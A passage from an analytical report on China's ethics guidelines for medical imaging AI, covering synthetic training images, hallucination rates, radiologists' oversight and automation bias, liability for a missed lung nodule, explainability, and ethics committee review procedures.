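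Moroianu and colleagues took Stable Diffusion, a public program that generates ordinary pictures from text, and trained it further on about 68,000 chest X-rays. They paired each X-ray with a description that gave the patient's age, ethnicity and sex, followed by the radiologist's summary. They then varied the sex and ethnicity in the descriptions to produce 565,154 synthetic images. The synthetic set had 97,903 X-rays of Asian patients, compared with 2,452 in the real training data.

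Software rejected images whose apparent age, sex or ethnicity did not match the description, but it did not check whether they showed the requested disease. A separate program recognised the diseases less well in synthetic images than in real ones, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.88, so some of the synthetic images probably had the wrong label.

Besides filling gaps, synthetic images are cheap and may be easier to share than patients' scans. But they are not automatically anonymous, because a generator can memorise a training scan and reproduce it closely enough to identify the patient. Moroianu and colleagues leave this risk to further research.

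### The four demands on synthetic data

Clause 5.1 makes four demands of researchers who use synthetic data for training.

The clause on knowing the limits of artificial training images names two, spurious correlation and the amplification of bias. *RoentMod*, a paper on a program that edits chest X-rays, gives an example of the first. When researchers ask the program for an enlarged heart, it often adds fluid in the lungs. A model trained on such images could learn to report an enlarged heart whenever an image shows fluid. Yasin Ibrahim and colleagues found an example of the second. One of their generators exaggerated the link between disease and age in the real data, making its healthy patients mostly young and its sick patients mostly old. Of the generators they tested, it did the least to reduce the age gap.

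**The guidelines ask for synthetic data to be labeled.** Without labels, one team's artificial images can end up in another team's training data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case in which each new X-ray generator was trained only on images from the previous one. By the fourth round, the share of men in the images had risen from 53% to 70%, ages had bunched around 60, and pneumonia had become much rarer. Generating more images did not prevent these changes, but mixing in real ones reduced them. Hospitals are unlikely to train on synthetic images alone for four rounds, but labels would let them keep enough real scans in their training data.

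The guidelines ask researchers to explain how artificial training images were generated, the conditions in which they are suitable, and their possible risks. For the nodule study, a useful statement would list the generator, the real scans it was trained on, the descriptions the team used, and the share of images the team discarded.

The guidelines let researchers mix synthetic and patient data if they disclose it. Researchers may not pass one off as the other, or use synthetic data to deliberately exaggerate a model's performance or get around ethics review. A team could argue that artificial images need no review because they involve no patients, even though the generator needed thousands of patients' scans.

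The word "deliberately" (刻意) leaves out teams that inflate their results by accident. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports that classifiers found a higher share of the cases in synthetic images than in matched real ones, because the synthetic images were easier to tell apart. Mahmoud Ibrahim and colleagues saw a small difference in the other direction on chest CT, so testing on synthetic images can make a model look better or worse than it is. The labelling and disclosure demands mention only training and data augmentation, so they do not clearly cover synthetic test images.

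One promising use of synthetic tests is to look for bias in groups with too few real patients. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) found that a model did worse on women in both real and synthetic X-rays. Mahmoud Ibrahim and colleagues checked a small real test set and a large synthetic one against a large real set, which they treated as the truth. In groups with fewer than 1,500 real images, the synthetic set's average error was 0.08, compared with 0.18 for the small real set. In larger groups, the real set was more accurate.

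This comparison probably makes the synthetic images look better than they are. The generator was trained on many of the same scans used as the "truth", an advantage that a hospital with few older patients would not have. A separate program recognised the intended age group in only about a third of the synthetic scans, compared with the fifth expected from guessing. Until someone repeats the test with a generator that was not trained on the comparison scans, a hospital should treat a synthetic result as a reason to recruit more real patients, not as proof that a model is fair.

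### When synthetic images help and when they harm

Synthetic images are poor substitutes for real ones. In a study by He and colleagues, models trained on 5,000 synthetic X-rays had a lower AUC on real X-rays than models trained on 5,000 real ones, by 0.13 for lung lesions and 0.08 for fractures. In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), accuracy fell significantly in every model once artificial images replaced more than 60% of the real embryo images.

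Adding synthetic images to real ones has had mixed results. A study by He and colleagues added 4,000 synthetic X-rays to 1,000 real ones and found no consistent gain. *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy* reports better predictions of diabetic eye disease on internal tests, but the gain disappeared on external ones. Moroianu and colleagues, by contrast, found that mixed training made no difference at the hospital that supplied the real X-rays but raised the AUC on three of four outside collections. In a study reviewed by Suleman and colleagues, artificial lesions produced an even larger gain, raising the external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933.

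*Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) suggests why adding synthetic images can backfire. They may have small flaws or unrealistic anatomical boundaries, and a model can learn these instead of the signs of a tumour. The risk grows with the share of synthetic images.

Training order seems to matter more than the number of images. Mahmoud Ibrahim and colleagues generated 40,000 CT images, with equal numbers for each combination of age group, sex and diagnosis, and combined them with real images in different ways. The scores use the same scale as before.

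| Training data | Average of ten groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images only | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| 500 real images mixed with the synthetic ones | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| 40,000 real images mixed with the synthetic ones | 0.852 | 0.31 |
| Synthetic images first, then 585 real ones | 0.805 | 0.524 |

The second and fourth rows use almost the same amount of data, but the worst-served group did far better when the model trained on real images last. When the team mixed everything together, synthetic images outnumbered real ones by 80 to 1, so the real ones had little effect. Training on the real images last allowed the model to correct what it had learned from the synthetic ones. Moroianu and colleagues also got their best results this way. With fewer than 10,000 real X-rays, their model matched one trained on all 66,000.

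The balance of patients in the synthetic CT images also mattered. When the images copied the uneven mix in the real data, the model did worse than one trained only on real images.

The method reduces the need for real data less than it appears to. Mahmoud Ibrahim and colleagues describe their model as needing a hundredth of the real data, but the generator that made its artificial images had learned from 62,829 real ones. A hospital with 585 scans could get the same benefit only by using a generator trained elsewhere that suited its own patients. The test covered only one disease and one dataset, so it doesn't show that the method would work for lung nodules.

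Better image generators may help, but the gains so far are modest. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compared two generators by training X-ray models only on their images. The better generator raised the models' AUC by about 0.01, while testing the models on X-rays from an outside hospital lowered it by about 0.06.

### Hallucination

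Under clause 2.6, any credible-looking output that does not match the facts or the input counts as hallucination, even if it is not wholly invented. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) lists examples such as anatomy that is not in the image, fluid reported around healthy lungs, and a finding on the wrong side of the body. Clause 5.2 asks researchers to watch for hallucination and distorted content, particularly when they use synthetic images, but sets no limit and gives no method of counting them.

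The measured error rate depends heavily on how the models are tested. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave 856 chest X-rays to six models and found errors in 61.9% to 82.3% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which are no longer their companies' newest models, both had error rates of about 71%. These figures include missed findings as well as invented ones. One of the three prompts also asked for possible diagnoses even when the X-ray was normal, which invites speculation. When Wang and Li asked only whether a particular finding was present, the error rate fell to 30% for GPT-5.1 and 21% for Gemini.

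*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower hallucination rates for specialised medical models. Three radiologists in Seoul rated reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing who or what had written them. They found hallucinations in 0.1% of ratings for reports written by radiologists, 0.3% for AIRead, a Korean commercial model, and 5.4% to 17.4% for four other models. Two of the researchers work for AIRead's maker, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

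Lim and colleagues counted as hallucinations only information that a single X-ray cannot supply, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, so an invented pneumonia did not count. By this measure, Alibaba's model Lingshu had a hallucination rate of 11%, but in 43% of the ratings of its reports, the rater recorded an unacceptable and clinically significant error. Many of those errors would probably be hallucinations under clause 2.6, because the report did not match the image.

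A model that works from text alone can also have a low rate. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a language model rearranged radiologists' reports into a standard layout.

| Task | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about X-rays (Wang and Li) | Invented or missed findings | 61.9% to 82.3% |
| Writing X-ray reports (Lim and colleagues) | Information that one X-ray cannot supply | 0.3% to 17.4% |
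| Rearranging written reports (*Autonomous Structuring*) | Content not in the original report | 1.0% for X-ray, 1.5% for CT |

A model with a low hallucination rate can also miss dangerous findings. He and colleagues repeatedly retrained a report-writing model on its own reports. Its hallucination rate stayed at about 20%, but the share of reports that gave a false all-clear to patients with serious disease rose from 13% to 40%. An ethics committee that asks for a hallucination rate should therefore also ask for the rate of missed findings.

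For image generators, the closest figures measure how often an image fails to match its description, which counts as hallucination under clause 2.6. Moroianu and colleagues discarded 9.4% of their descriptions because repeated attempts had not produced an image of a patient of the right age, sex and ethnicity. In the CT study by Mahmoud Ibrahim and colleagues, a checking program classified about 15% of images as a different sex from the one requested, though some of those classifications may be wrong. Neither figure measures how often a generator invents a nodule or leaves one out. To find out, the nodule team would need radiologists to examine a random sample of its synthetic scans before training on the rest.

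## Who makes the diagnosis, and who answers for a mistake?

The guidelines require a doctor to make the diagnosis. Under China's Civil Code, the hospital usually pays if a negligent mistake harms the patient. Giving a doctor the final say may not protect patients, because doctors in several experiments followed an AI model's wrong advice.

### The doctor's decision

Under clause 3.3, AI only assists, and the doctor must base the final decision on professional knowledge and the patient's circumstances. Clause 4.3 extends human responsibility to the design and deployment of the technology and calls for research results that others can trace and audit.

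Existing binding law is consistent with this. Article 2 of the Law on Physicians (2021) defines a physician as a qualified, registered professional, so a program cannot be one. China's rules on online care forbid AI to replace a doctor or issue prescriptions, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners. In June 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a draft security guide for healthcare AI. Under the draft, doctors must review and confirm the system's diagnoses and treatment plans and not rely on it blindly, according to LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026).

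The guidelines do not specify how much work the doctor has to do. Formally, a radiologist has made the final diagnosis whether they click "confirm" after five seconds or study every slice before looking at the model's marks.

### The patient's right to refuse

Clause 3.3 gives patients the right to be told about AI and to refuse it. This right is separate from consent to research and goes further than current law. Chambers finds an explicit duty to tell patients about AI only in limited situations, such as invasive examinations and robot-assisted surgery. That duty probably wouldn't cover an ordinary chest CT that a radiologist reads with a nodule detector. The draft security guide would also let patients refuse AI-assisted services, and *Legal Risk Assessment and Prevention in Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Health Care* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving doctors the same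 right.

Refusing AI may be hard in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes a US hospital system where a program checks scans for blood clots in the lungs as they arrive and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologists' queue. If a patient there opted out, the scan would keep its ordinary place, and radiologists might take longer to find a dangerous clot. A hospital should explain this before the patient decides. The guidelines do not specify when to tell patients, whether to do so in writing, or what to do with an unconscious patient in an emergency.

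### A missed nodule

Suppose a woman has a chest CT at a hospital that uses a registered nodule detector. The scan shows an 8-millimetre nodule near the chest wall, but the model does not flag it. The radiologist reports nothing abnormal, and 14 months later the woman learns that she has advanced lung cancer.

The patient's most obvious claim is a tort claim against the hospital. Under Article 1218 of the Civil Code, available in English as China Justice Observer's *Civil Code of China* (2020), a hospital must compensate a patient harmed through its own or its staff's fault. The patient must prove a wrongful act, harm, a causal link and fault, and Chambers considers fault the hardest to prove. Under Article 1221, the test for fault is whether the care met the medical standard of the time.

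Expert reviewers would therefore ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the nodule. They should ideally read the scan among others, because a nodule is much easier to find when a reader knows it is there. The woman must also show that the delay made her worse off, which may be difficult if the cancer was already aggressive.

The hospital could not defend itself just by citing the model's result. Chinese law has no "safe harbour" for doctors who use AI, and the hospital still has to check the output independently. Zhang Xiaomei (2026), in *诊断辅助人工智能应用情境下医疗损害责任认定*, argues that a model's output is not itself the medical standard of the time, and that courts should examine whether the doctor prudently reassessed it. Courts would then look more at how the radiologist worked than at whether the radiologist was right. Zhang also expects the standard to change. If most comparable hospitals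 come to use nodule detectors, a patient might argue that a hospital was at fault for not having one.

The woman could also claim that the model was defective. Because a registered detector is a medical device, she can seek compensation from either its maker or the hospital, which can then recover the money from the maker. But one missed nodule doesn't prove a defect, since a model with 90% sensitivity misses one in ten even when it works as described. According to Chambers, courts usually check whether the product met the relevant standards, and then ask experts whether an obvious improvement would have prevented the harm. A missing warning can also be a defect.

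| What happened | Who would probably pay | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Most radiologists would have seen the nodule | The hospital | Substandard reading, and harm from the delay |
| The maker could easily have fixed the fault in the model | The maker, or the hospital first | The defect, and harm from it |
| The maker knew that the model missed nodules near the chest wall and gave no warning | The maker, or the hospital first | The missing warning, and harm from it |
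| The radiologist was careless and the model was defective | The hospital and the maker, in unsettled shares | Both faults, and harm from them |
| Few radiologists would have seen the nodule, and the model performed as described | Probably nobody | No fault or defect to prove |

The case in the last row may be common, because small, faint nodules are hard for both people and models to detect. A patient in that position is harmed but would get no compensation under either the guidelines or the Civil Code's rules on fault and defects.

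The patient could have fewer options if the model were still under study. Chinese law defines a product mainly by whether it is meant for sale, so a hospital's own experimental detector might not count as one. She would then have to rely on her claim for medical fault. That claim would be much easier to prove if the hospital had let the model report scans with no doctor involved, because Article 1222 presumes fault when a hospital breaks the rules on diagnosis and treatment, or when it hides or alters records.

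Ultrasound makes it harder to separate the doctor's mistake from the model's, because the person holding the probe determines which images the model receives. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. With only five patients, that is a range of two to five correct results, but a court still could not judge such a model without knowing how the operator used it.

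### Court cases and proposals

No Chinese court seems to have published a judgment on an imaging model's wrong diagnosis. Chambers reports no precedents involving AI that experts cannot examine, and the only lawsuit Yang and colleagues describe is an American privacy case against Google. The table is therefore a prediction based on general law.

Contracts will probably influence who ends up paying for a mistake. Chambers reports that hospitals usually accept legal responsibility for the final diagnosis when they license an AI system, and that some contracts require the hospital to carry liability insurance. A patient can still sue the maker, but the contract may leave the hospital with most of the cost.

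Yang and colleagues propose that the hospital and the maker should be jointly liable when careless treatment and a defective product both contribute to a patient's harm. The patient could collect full compensation, and an expert body would then help divide the amount between the hospital and the maker. This is a good solution for patients, who cannot know whether the software or the radiologist was more to blame. Liu Xieci and Zhang Biyu (2024), in *人工智能辅助医疗侵权的归责困境与消解*, would also make it easier for patients to prove their case, but neither proposal is law.

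How a hospital organises scan readings could also affect who is blamed for a mistake. In a US mock trial, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Chinese courts do not use American-style juries, but a Chinese hospital could still use a record of two readings as evidence of care.

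### Do doctors notice when the model is wrong?

Doctors miss many of the model's mistakes. The missed nodule is an example of what Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* calls automation complacency, in which a doctor trusts a model that has overlooked something. Automation bias is the broader term for relying too much on the machine's result, whether positive or negative.

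The closest test of complacency is a small experiment from July 2026, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham asked ten readers to interpret mammograms on their own and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at the images slightly less closely when the tool had missed the cancer.

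The result is based on only 14 cancers, and the order of the two sessions may have affected it, because all the readers worked unaided first. The researchers called the work a pilot study. But a fall of 32 percentage points is too large to ignore, and a doctor's final say is supposed to help in exactly these cases.

Wrong positive advice can mislead doctors too. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a Milan study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the standard scale of suspicion. When radiologists saw the AI's advice first, they followed the altered recommendation in 36.1% of those cases. When they formed their own opinion first, they still changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 33.9%.

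The small difference between these figures is discouraging, because hospitals often consider an independent first reading a good safeguard. The Milan team still recommends one. It at least records what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's result, which would help a court reconstruct the mistake.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Dratsch and colleagues) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The AI was simulated, and its error rate was far higher than a hospital should accept from a real product. The experiment therefore shows how strongly advice can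 influence a doctor, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

A doctor can also read an image correctly and still mismanage the patient by following the AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology trainees saw incorrect AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A hospital that checked only the wording of their reports would miss these changes.

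### What happens in ordinary practice

The best evidence from daily work is the US blood-clot study, which covered 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases when it found no clot and 84% when it found one. They rejected 30% of its positive results in the first year and 12% in the second.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped questioning it. The 97% agreement does not prove that they accepted its results without checking, because most scans contain no clot and the AI's negative results should usually be correct. Death rates stayed roughly the same while the number of these scans each radiologist read per month almost doubled. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study did not randomly assign scans to be read with or without AI, and a modest rise in missed clots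 might not show up in overall deaths.

Radiologists also differed greatly, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive results and others almost none, even after years of use. A patient's protection under clause 3.3 would therefore depend partly on which radiologist was on duty.

### Is a doctor with AI better than either alone?

Seeing an AI's predictions often does not make radiologists more accurate. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest experiments on this, with 227 professional radiologists. They assessed chest X-rays with the image alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance, while seeing the clinical history did.

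AI help improved the radiologists' judgement when the AI's predictions were confident and worsened it when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that explain this. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray. For example, a blood vessel seen end-on can look like a nodule, and this resemblance may cause the doctor and the model to make the same error, so their agreement should add little confidence.

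Doctors can give AI too little weight on average and still follow it into errors. The mammography experiments measured what happened when the AI's advice was wrong, and even a doctor who undervalues a model will sometimes defer to it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's advice with their own judgment properly, most cases should go either to a doctor or to the AI alone. Clause 3.3 rules out leaving cases to the AI alone.

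Their experiment used a model from 2019 and measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, not a confirmed diagnosis. Newer models are probably more accurate, which could strengthen the case for using them alone. A 2026 randomised trial of diagnosis, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), also gives that case some support. Doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but not reliably better than AI alone.

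Other designs do work. In the MASAI breast screening trial, the AI helped organise the reading of mammograms as well as advising doctors. Clause 3.3 would allow this because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

### Do doctors lose their skills?

A doctor can overrule a model only if the doctor can still read the scan without it. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI.

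That is six fewer patients per 100 after only about three months. But the detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. If AI normally raises detection, something else may also have changed, such as the mix of patients or how busy the doctors were.

A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 patients at one centre between 2021 and 2023, half of whom were examined with AI. Doctors with high detection rates kept improving even without AI, and those with low rates stayed about the same. Neither study assigned doctors at random to long-term use of AI, so the question remains open. Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026) reports a US study of 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill, but this does not show what would happen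 if the hospital took the AI away.

Reading a CT scan differs from steering a camera, so these results may not apply to radiologists. Trainees are probably at greater risk, because they could qualify without having read many scans alone. The guidelines call for ethics training but not for practice without AI. A hospital could protect these skills fairly cheaply by having radiologists read some scans unaided and comparing the results.

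### Black boxes and the demand for explanation

Clause 2.5 defines a black box as a system whose inner structure is unclear, so people can learn its patterns only by comparing inputs with outputs. Under clause 5.2, researchers should explain such models so that doctors and regulators can "understand and trust" (理解与信任) their diagnostic outputs. Read strictly, the clauses conflict, because researchers would have to explain inner workings that nobody understands. The clauses are easier to reconcile if a description of how the model behaves in tests counts as an explanation. Clause 2.7 is compatible with this reading, because it requires only that a particular audience can understand the reasons for the system's behaviour.

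Lawyers use the term "black box" differently. Chambers argues that diagnostic AI in China is not yet a black box, because experts can always examine its logic. Experts can inspect a nodule detector's code and its millions of internal numbers, but that does not normally reveal why the detector cleared a particular patient's scan. A court that relied on this inspection could find programming errors and still miss a flaw the model had learned from its training data.

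The usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that influenced the model most. The Milan study used a common method called Grad-CAM. An image model turns a scan into many coarse grids, each recording where a certain pattern, such as a round edge, appears. Grad-CAM calculates how much the cancer score depends on each grid, weights the grids accordingly, and lays their sum over the scan. The colours show roughly which areas influenced the score, but not which features in those areas did. Other methods show similar past cases with a known diagnosis, or list features such as a nodule's size and density.

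A heat map can look sensible and still misrepresent how the model works. Researchers can test the map by covering the highlighted area and running the model again. If the score hardly changes, the map was probably misleading. They can also scramble the model's internal numbers and redraw the map, which should then look very different. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns that a plausible map does not prove that it reflects the model's actual reasoning, and does not prevent doctors from relying on the model too much. Clause 5.2 does not call for any test of an explanation.

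Evidence on whether heat maps protect patients is mixed. In Milan, the share of cases in which radiologists followed wrong advice fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when they used heat maps. But every radiologist used the maps in the last of three sessions, so practice may have helped. The researchers had also altered the model's recommendations. If the maps still showed the model's original output, a mismatch between map and recommendation could have revealed the error, whereas the map from a model that is really wrong would match its mistake. An earlier randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also cites, found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice.

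Heat maps would have done little to help the woman with the missed nodule. The US clot detector shows a heat map only when it finds something. Otherwise it displays a grey indicator, which gives the radiologist no explanation to question.

Some ethicists argue that validation matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective. On this view, a nodule detector that has performed well in trials at many hospitals deserves more trust than a poorly tested one with convincing heat maps. The best reply is that a model can get good average results for a bad reason. Some models detected collapsed lungs by relying on chest drains, which are used to treat the condition. They would have scored well in any hospital where most such patients had drains, and a heat map might have exposed the shortcut.

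Explanations seem more useful to developers looking for faults than to doctors deciding about one patient. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* argues for requiring evidence that an explanation measurably benefits clinical work. That would be a better standard than clause 5.2's, because trust helps patients only when the model is right. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer would satisfy the clause but make the mistake harder to catch.

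### Is the doctor's sign-off worth its cost?

Critics of a mandatory sign-off raise two objections that partly conflict. One is that doctors will approve whatever the model outputs, so the check becomes a formality. The other is that doctors will intervene too much and worsen the results of a more accurate model. Yang and colleagues add that if doctors recheck every output, AI saves little time and may even add work, which pushes hospitals to let it take over in practice.

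In the earlier example of 1,000 chest CTs, the model cleared 865 scans, 10 of which contained a nodule. Rereading all 865 at five minutes each would take about 72 hours. Radiologists would find about seven of the ten if they caught the model's misses at the unaided rate in the Nottingham experiment, and about four at the rate with AI. That experiment used mammograms, so its results may not apply to CT, but the example shows that how carefully doctors check matters as much as whether they sign.

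With a nodule detector, much of the doctor's review would be needed anyway, because the model looks only for nodules and someone still has to check the heart, the bones and the rest of the lungs. The objection to requiring review is stronger for tasks with a single question, such as breast screening, where a model might safely clear the lowest-risk images alone. Some other countries allow AI to act without a doctor in narrow cases, but clause 3.3 makes no exception, however good the evidence.

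Accountability is not the best argument for the rule, though defenders often use it. The hospital pays for its staff's mistakes and the maker pays for a defective product, and the law could keep it that way without requiring a doctor to sign every scan. A signature may even make it easier to blame the doctor for a fault in the software.

The stronger argument for having a doctor make the diagnosis is that a model can fail in rare cases and may lack information the doctor has. The pancreatic cancer model PANDA had not learned to recognise acute pancreatitis, a condition any hospital doctor knows. Doctors also have the patient's history, which improved diagnosis in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Future models could receive more of this information, but no test set contains every unusual patient or faulty scan.

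The rule is therefore reasonable for now, at least for models that do one narrow task, but it needs evidence that the radiologist's check works. A hospital could record the radiologist's first opinion, the model's result and the final decision, as the thyroid review recommends. It could then count how often the radiologist corrected the model and how often the radiologist abandoned a correct opinion because of the model's wrong result. If radiologists rarely caught mistakes and often introduced them, requiring their signature would not protect patients.

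## What must an ethics committee check, before and after a model is in use?

Before a study starts, the committee checks its purpose, design, records and data security. Once the model is in use, the committee should also watch for performance drift. Existing review procedures suit the initial checks fairly well but are poorly suited to monitoring drift, because committees follow research projects and much of the drift will happen after the project has ended.

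### Questions for the nodule study

Clause 5.3 of the guidelines sets out four review points, and clause 4.4 deals with conflicts of interest. A committee could put them to the nodule team like this:

| Provision | Question | What a good answer would include |
|---|---|---|
| Legality and value | Which clinical problem would the model solve, and will the study include enough patients to show it? | A specific group of patients and a sample-size calculation |
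| Transparency and traceable records | Can you show which version of the model read a given test scan, and what it reported? | A dated log that includes the tests that went badly |
| Follow-up review | How will you notice a change in accuracy, and who can switch the model off? | A weekly measure, a warning limit and a named person |
| Data security | Who may open the scans, and what will you do if they leak? | A list of users and an emergency plan |
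| Conflicts of interest | Who gains if the model does well? | Shares, fees, patents and licence income, including the hospital's |

The committee can easily check the sample size. If the team expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants a 95% confidence interval of about five percentage points either way, it needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or about 140 patients with a nodule. If one patient in ten has a nodule, the team needs about 1,400 scans. Article 18 of the 2023 Measures requires the team to submit a scientific assessment with its application, so the committee doesn't have to judge the science alone.

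Under the second review point in clause 5.3, the committee checks whether the team has properly discussed and tested the model on different devices. The point doesn't mention different hospitals or populations, which appear only in clause 5.2, so a committee that worked from clause 5.3 alone could approve a model tested on three scanners in one hospital.

### Conflicts of interest

Clause 4.4 leaves the research team to manage its own conflicts of interest. Researchers disclose any interest that could affect the study's objectivity, assess the risk and plan how to avoid it. Under the 2023 Measures, the ethics committee also examines a declaration from the team, and any committee member with an interest in the study must step aside.

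A lead radiologist who owns shares in the company that will sell a nodule detector could still settle doubtful labels in the model's favour after disclosing the shares. The committee could ask for radiologists with no stake to label the test scans, and for a statistician outside the team to hold those scans until the model is finished.

The hospital's own interest is harder to deal with. If the hospital stands to earn licence fees, every employee on its committee has some reason to approve the study. The Measures forbid interference in a review and require some members from outside the institution, but they don't set a minimum number of outsiders. Sending the study to another hospital's committee would better avoid this conflict. Article 14 allows this when a hospital has no committee or its committee can't adequately review the study, which could arguably include a committee that can't be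 impartial.

### Procedure under the two sets of rules

A hospital project on imaging AI will often come under both the 2023 Measures, because it uses patients' data, and the 2026 AI ethics measures, because the resulting model could affect people's health.

| | 2023 Measures | 2026 AI ethics measures |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | At least seven members, from fields such as medicine, bioethics and law, and from outside the institution | At least seven members, including experts in AI technology and its applications |
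| Time to decide | 30 days after accepting the application | 30 days, longer in complex cases |
| Votes needed | More than half of all members | Not stated |
| Follow-up | At least every 12 months | Generally at least every 12 months, or every six for listed high-risk projects |
| Anonymised data | Possible exemption from review | No such exemption |
| Appeal | Not mentioned | Within three working days |

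Neither set of rules forbids a hospital from using one committee for both. The hospital could add AI experts to its existing committee and review the nodule study once. Hiring an outside adviser would not be enough, because advisers cannot vote and the 2026 measures require some members to have AI expertise.

The voting rules could still conflict. On points the 2026 measures don't cover, the general measures of September 2023 apply, and they require approval by two-thirds of the members present. If all seven members attend, that means five votes, whereas four are enough under the separate 2023 Measures. The general measures give way to special rules for a particular sector, so a hospital could argue that four votes are enough, though a cautious one would seek five.

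Article 32 of the 2023 Measures might exempt a university team from ethics review if it trains a nodule model on anonymised scans. But if the model could pose ethical risks to life or health, the 2026 measures still require the team to apply for review. If the project is low-risk, the team could ask for the simplified procedure, in which two committee members review it.

Under either set of rules, two members can also do the follow-up review of an approved study, although the 2026 measures don't allow this for projects that have changed substantially. Model drift would normally come up at this stage, but no rule requires either member to understand AI. If the two disagree, the full committee must meet.

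The English translation by Geopolitechs lists "approval after modification" among the possible decisions in Article 16. But the Chinese text has 修改后再审, which means that the team must change its plan and go through review again.

### Is imaging AI on the high-risk list?

The 2026 measures require an outside expert check for three kinds of project: systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can sway public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. Most imaging AI is probably not on this list. Only the third kind is likely to matter for scans, and the measures do not define "highly autonomous".

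A model that clears normal scans by itself is almost certainly highly autonomous, while one that marks possible nodules for a radiologist is not, in any ordinary sense. A model that moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue falls somewhere between, because it changes how long patients wait without anyone approving the change, but a radiologist still reads every scan.

The entry covers the research and development of such systems and does not mention their use. A team building a model to clear scans without a doctor would therefore probably need the expert check, even if doctors read every scan during the trial. If the hospital later used the model without a doctor, it would go against clause 3.3, which leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. A project that follows clause 3.3 throughout will usually stay off the list.

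The introduction to the English translation of the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* describes these systems as ones that "could endanger human life". The Chinese entry also covers risks to personal health.

Under the general measures, the hospital's own committee first decides whether a project is on the list. The hospital has some reason to prefer that it isn't. If the project is listed, the committee reviews it, and then the province or the responsible ministry appoints at least five outside experts. They have 30 days to judge whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of them must agree. Follow-up then takes place about every six months.

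Article 26 of the 2026 measures allows listed projects to skip the expert check if the state already registers or approves the technology and makes ethics part of that process, as with generative AI services. In its explanation of the measures, the industry ministry says this exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies. A model that writes radiology reports might qualify if it is a registered generative service. Article 34 of the general measures has a similar exemption for any listed activity that needs official approval. A medical device approval might therefore count, but only if the regulator also examined the ethics.

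Neither article removes the committee's own review, and neither does the emergency procedure in Article 27, though it cuts the time to about 72 hours. Article 35 lets a ministry's special rules on AI ethics review take priority in its own sector, but the 2023 Measures never mention AI, so they probably don't override the requirement for AI experts.

### What causes performance drift?

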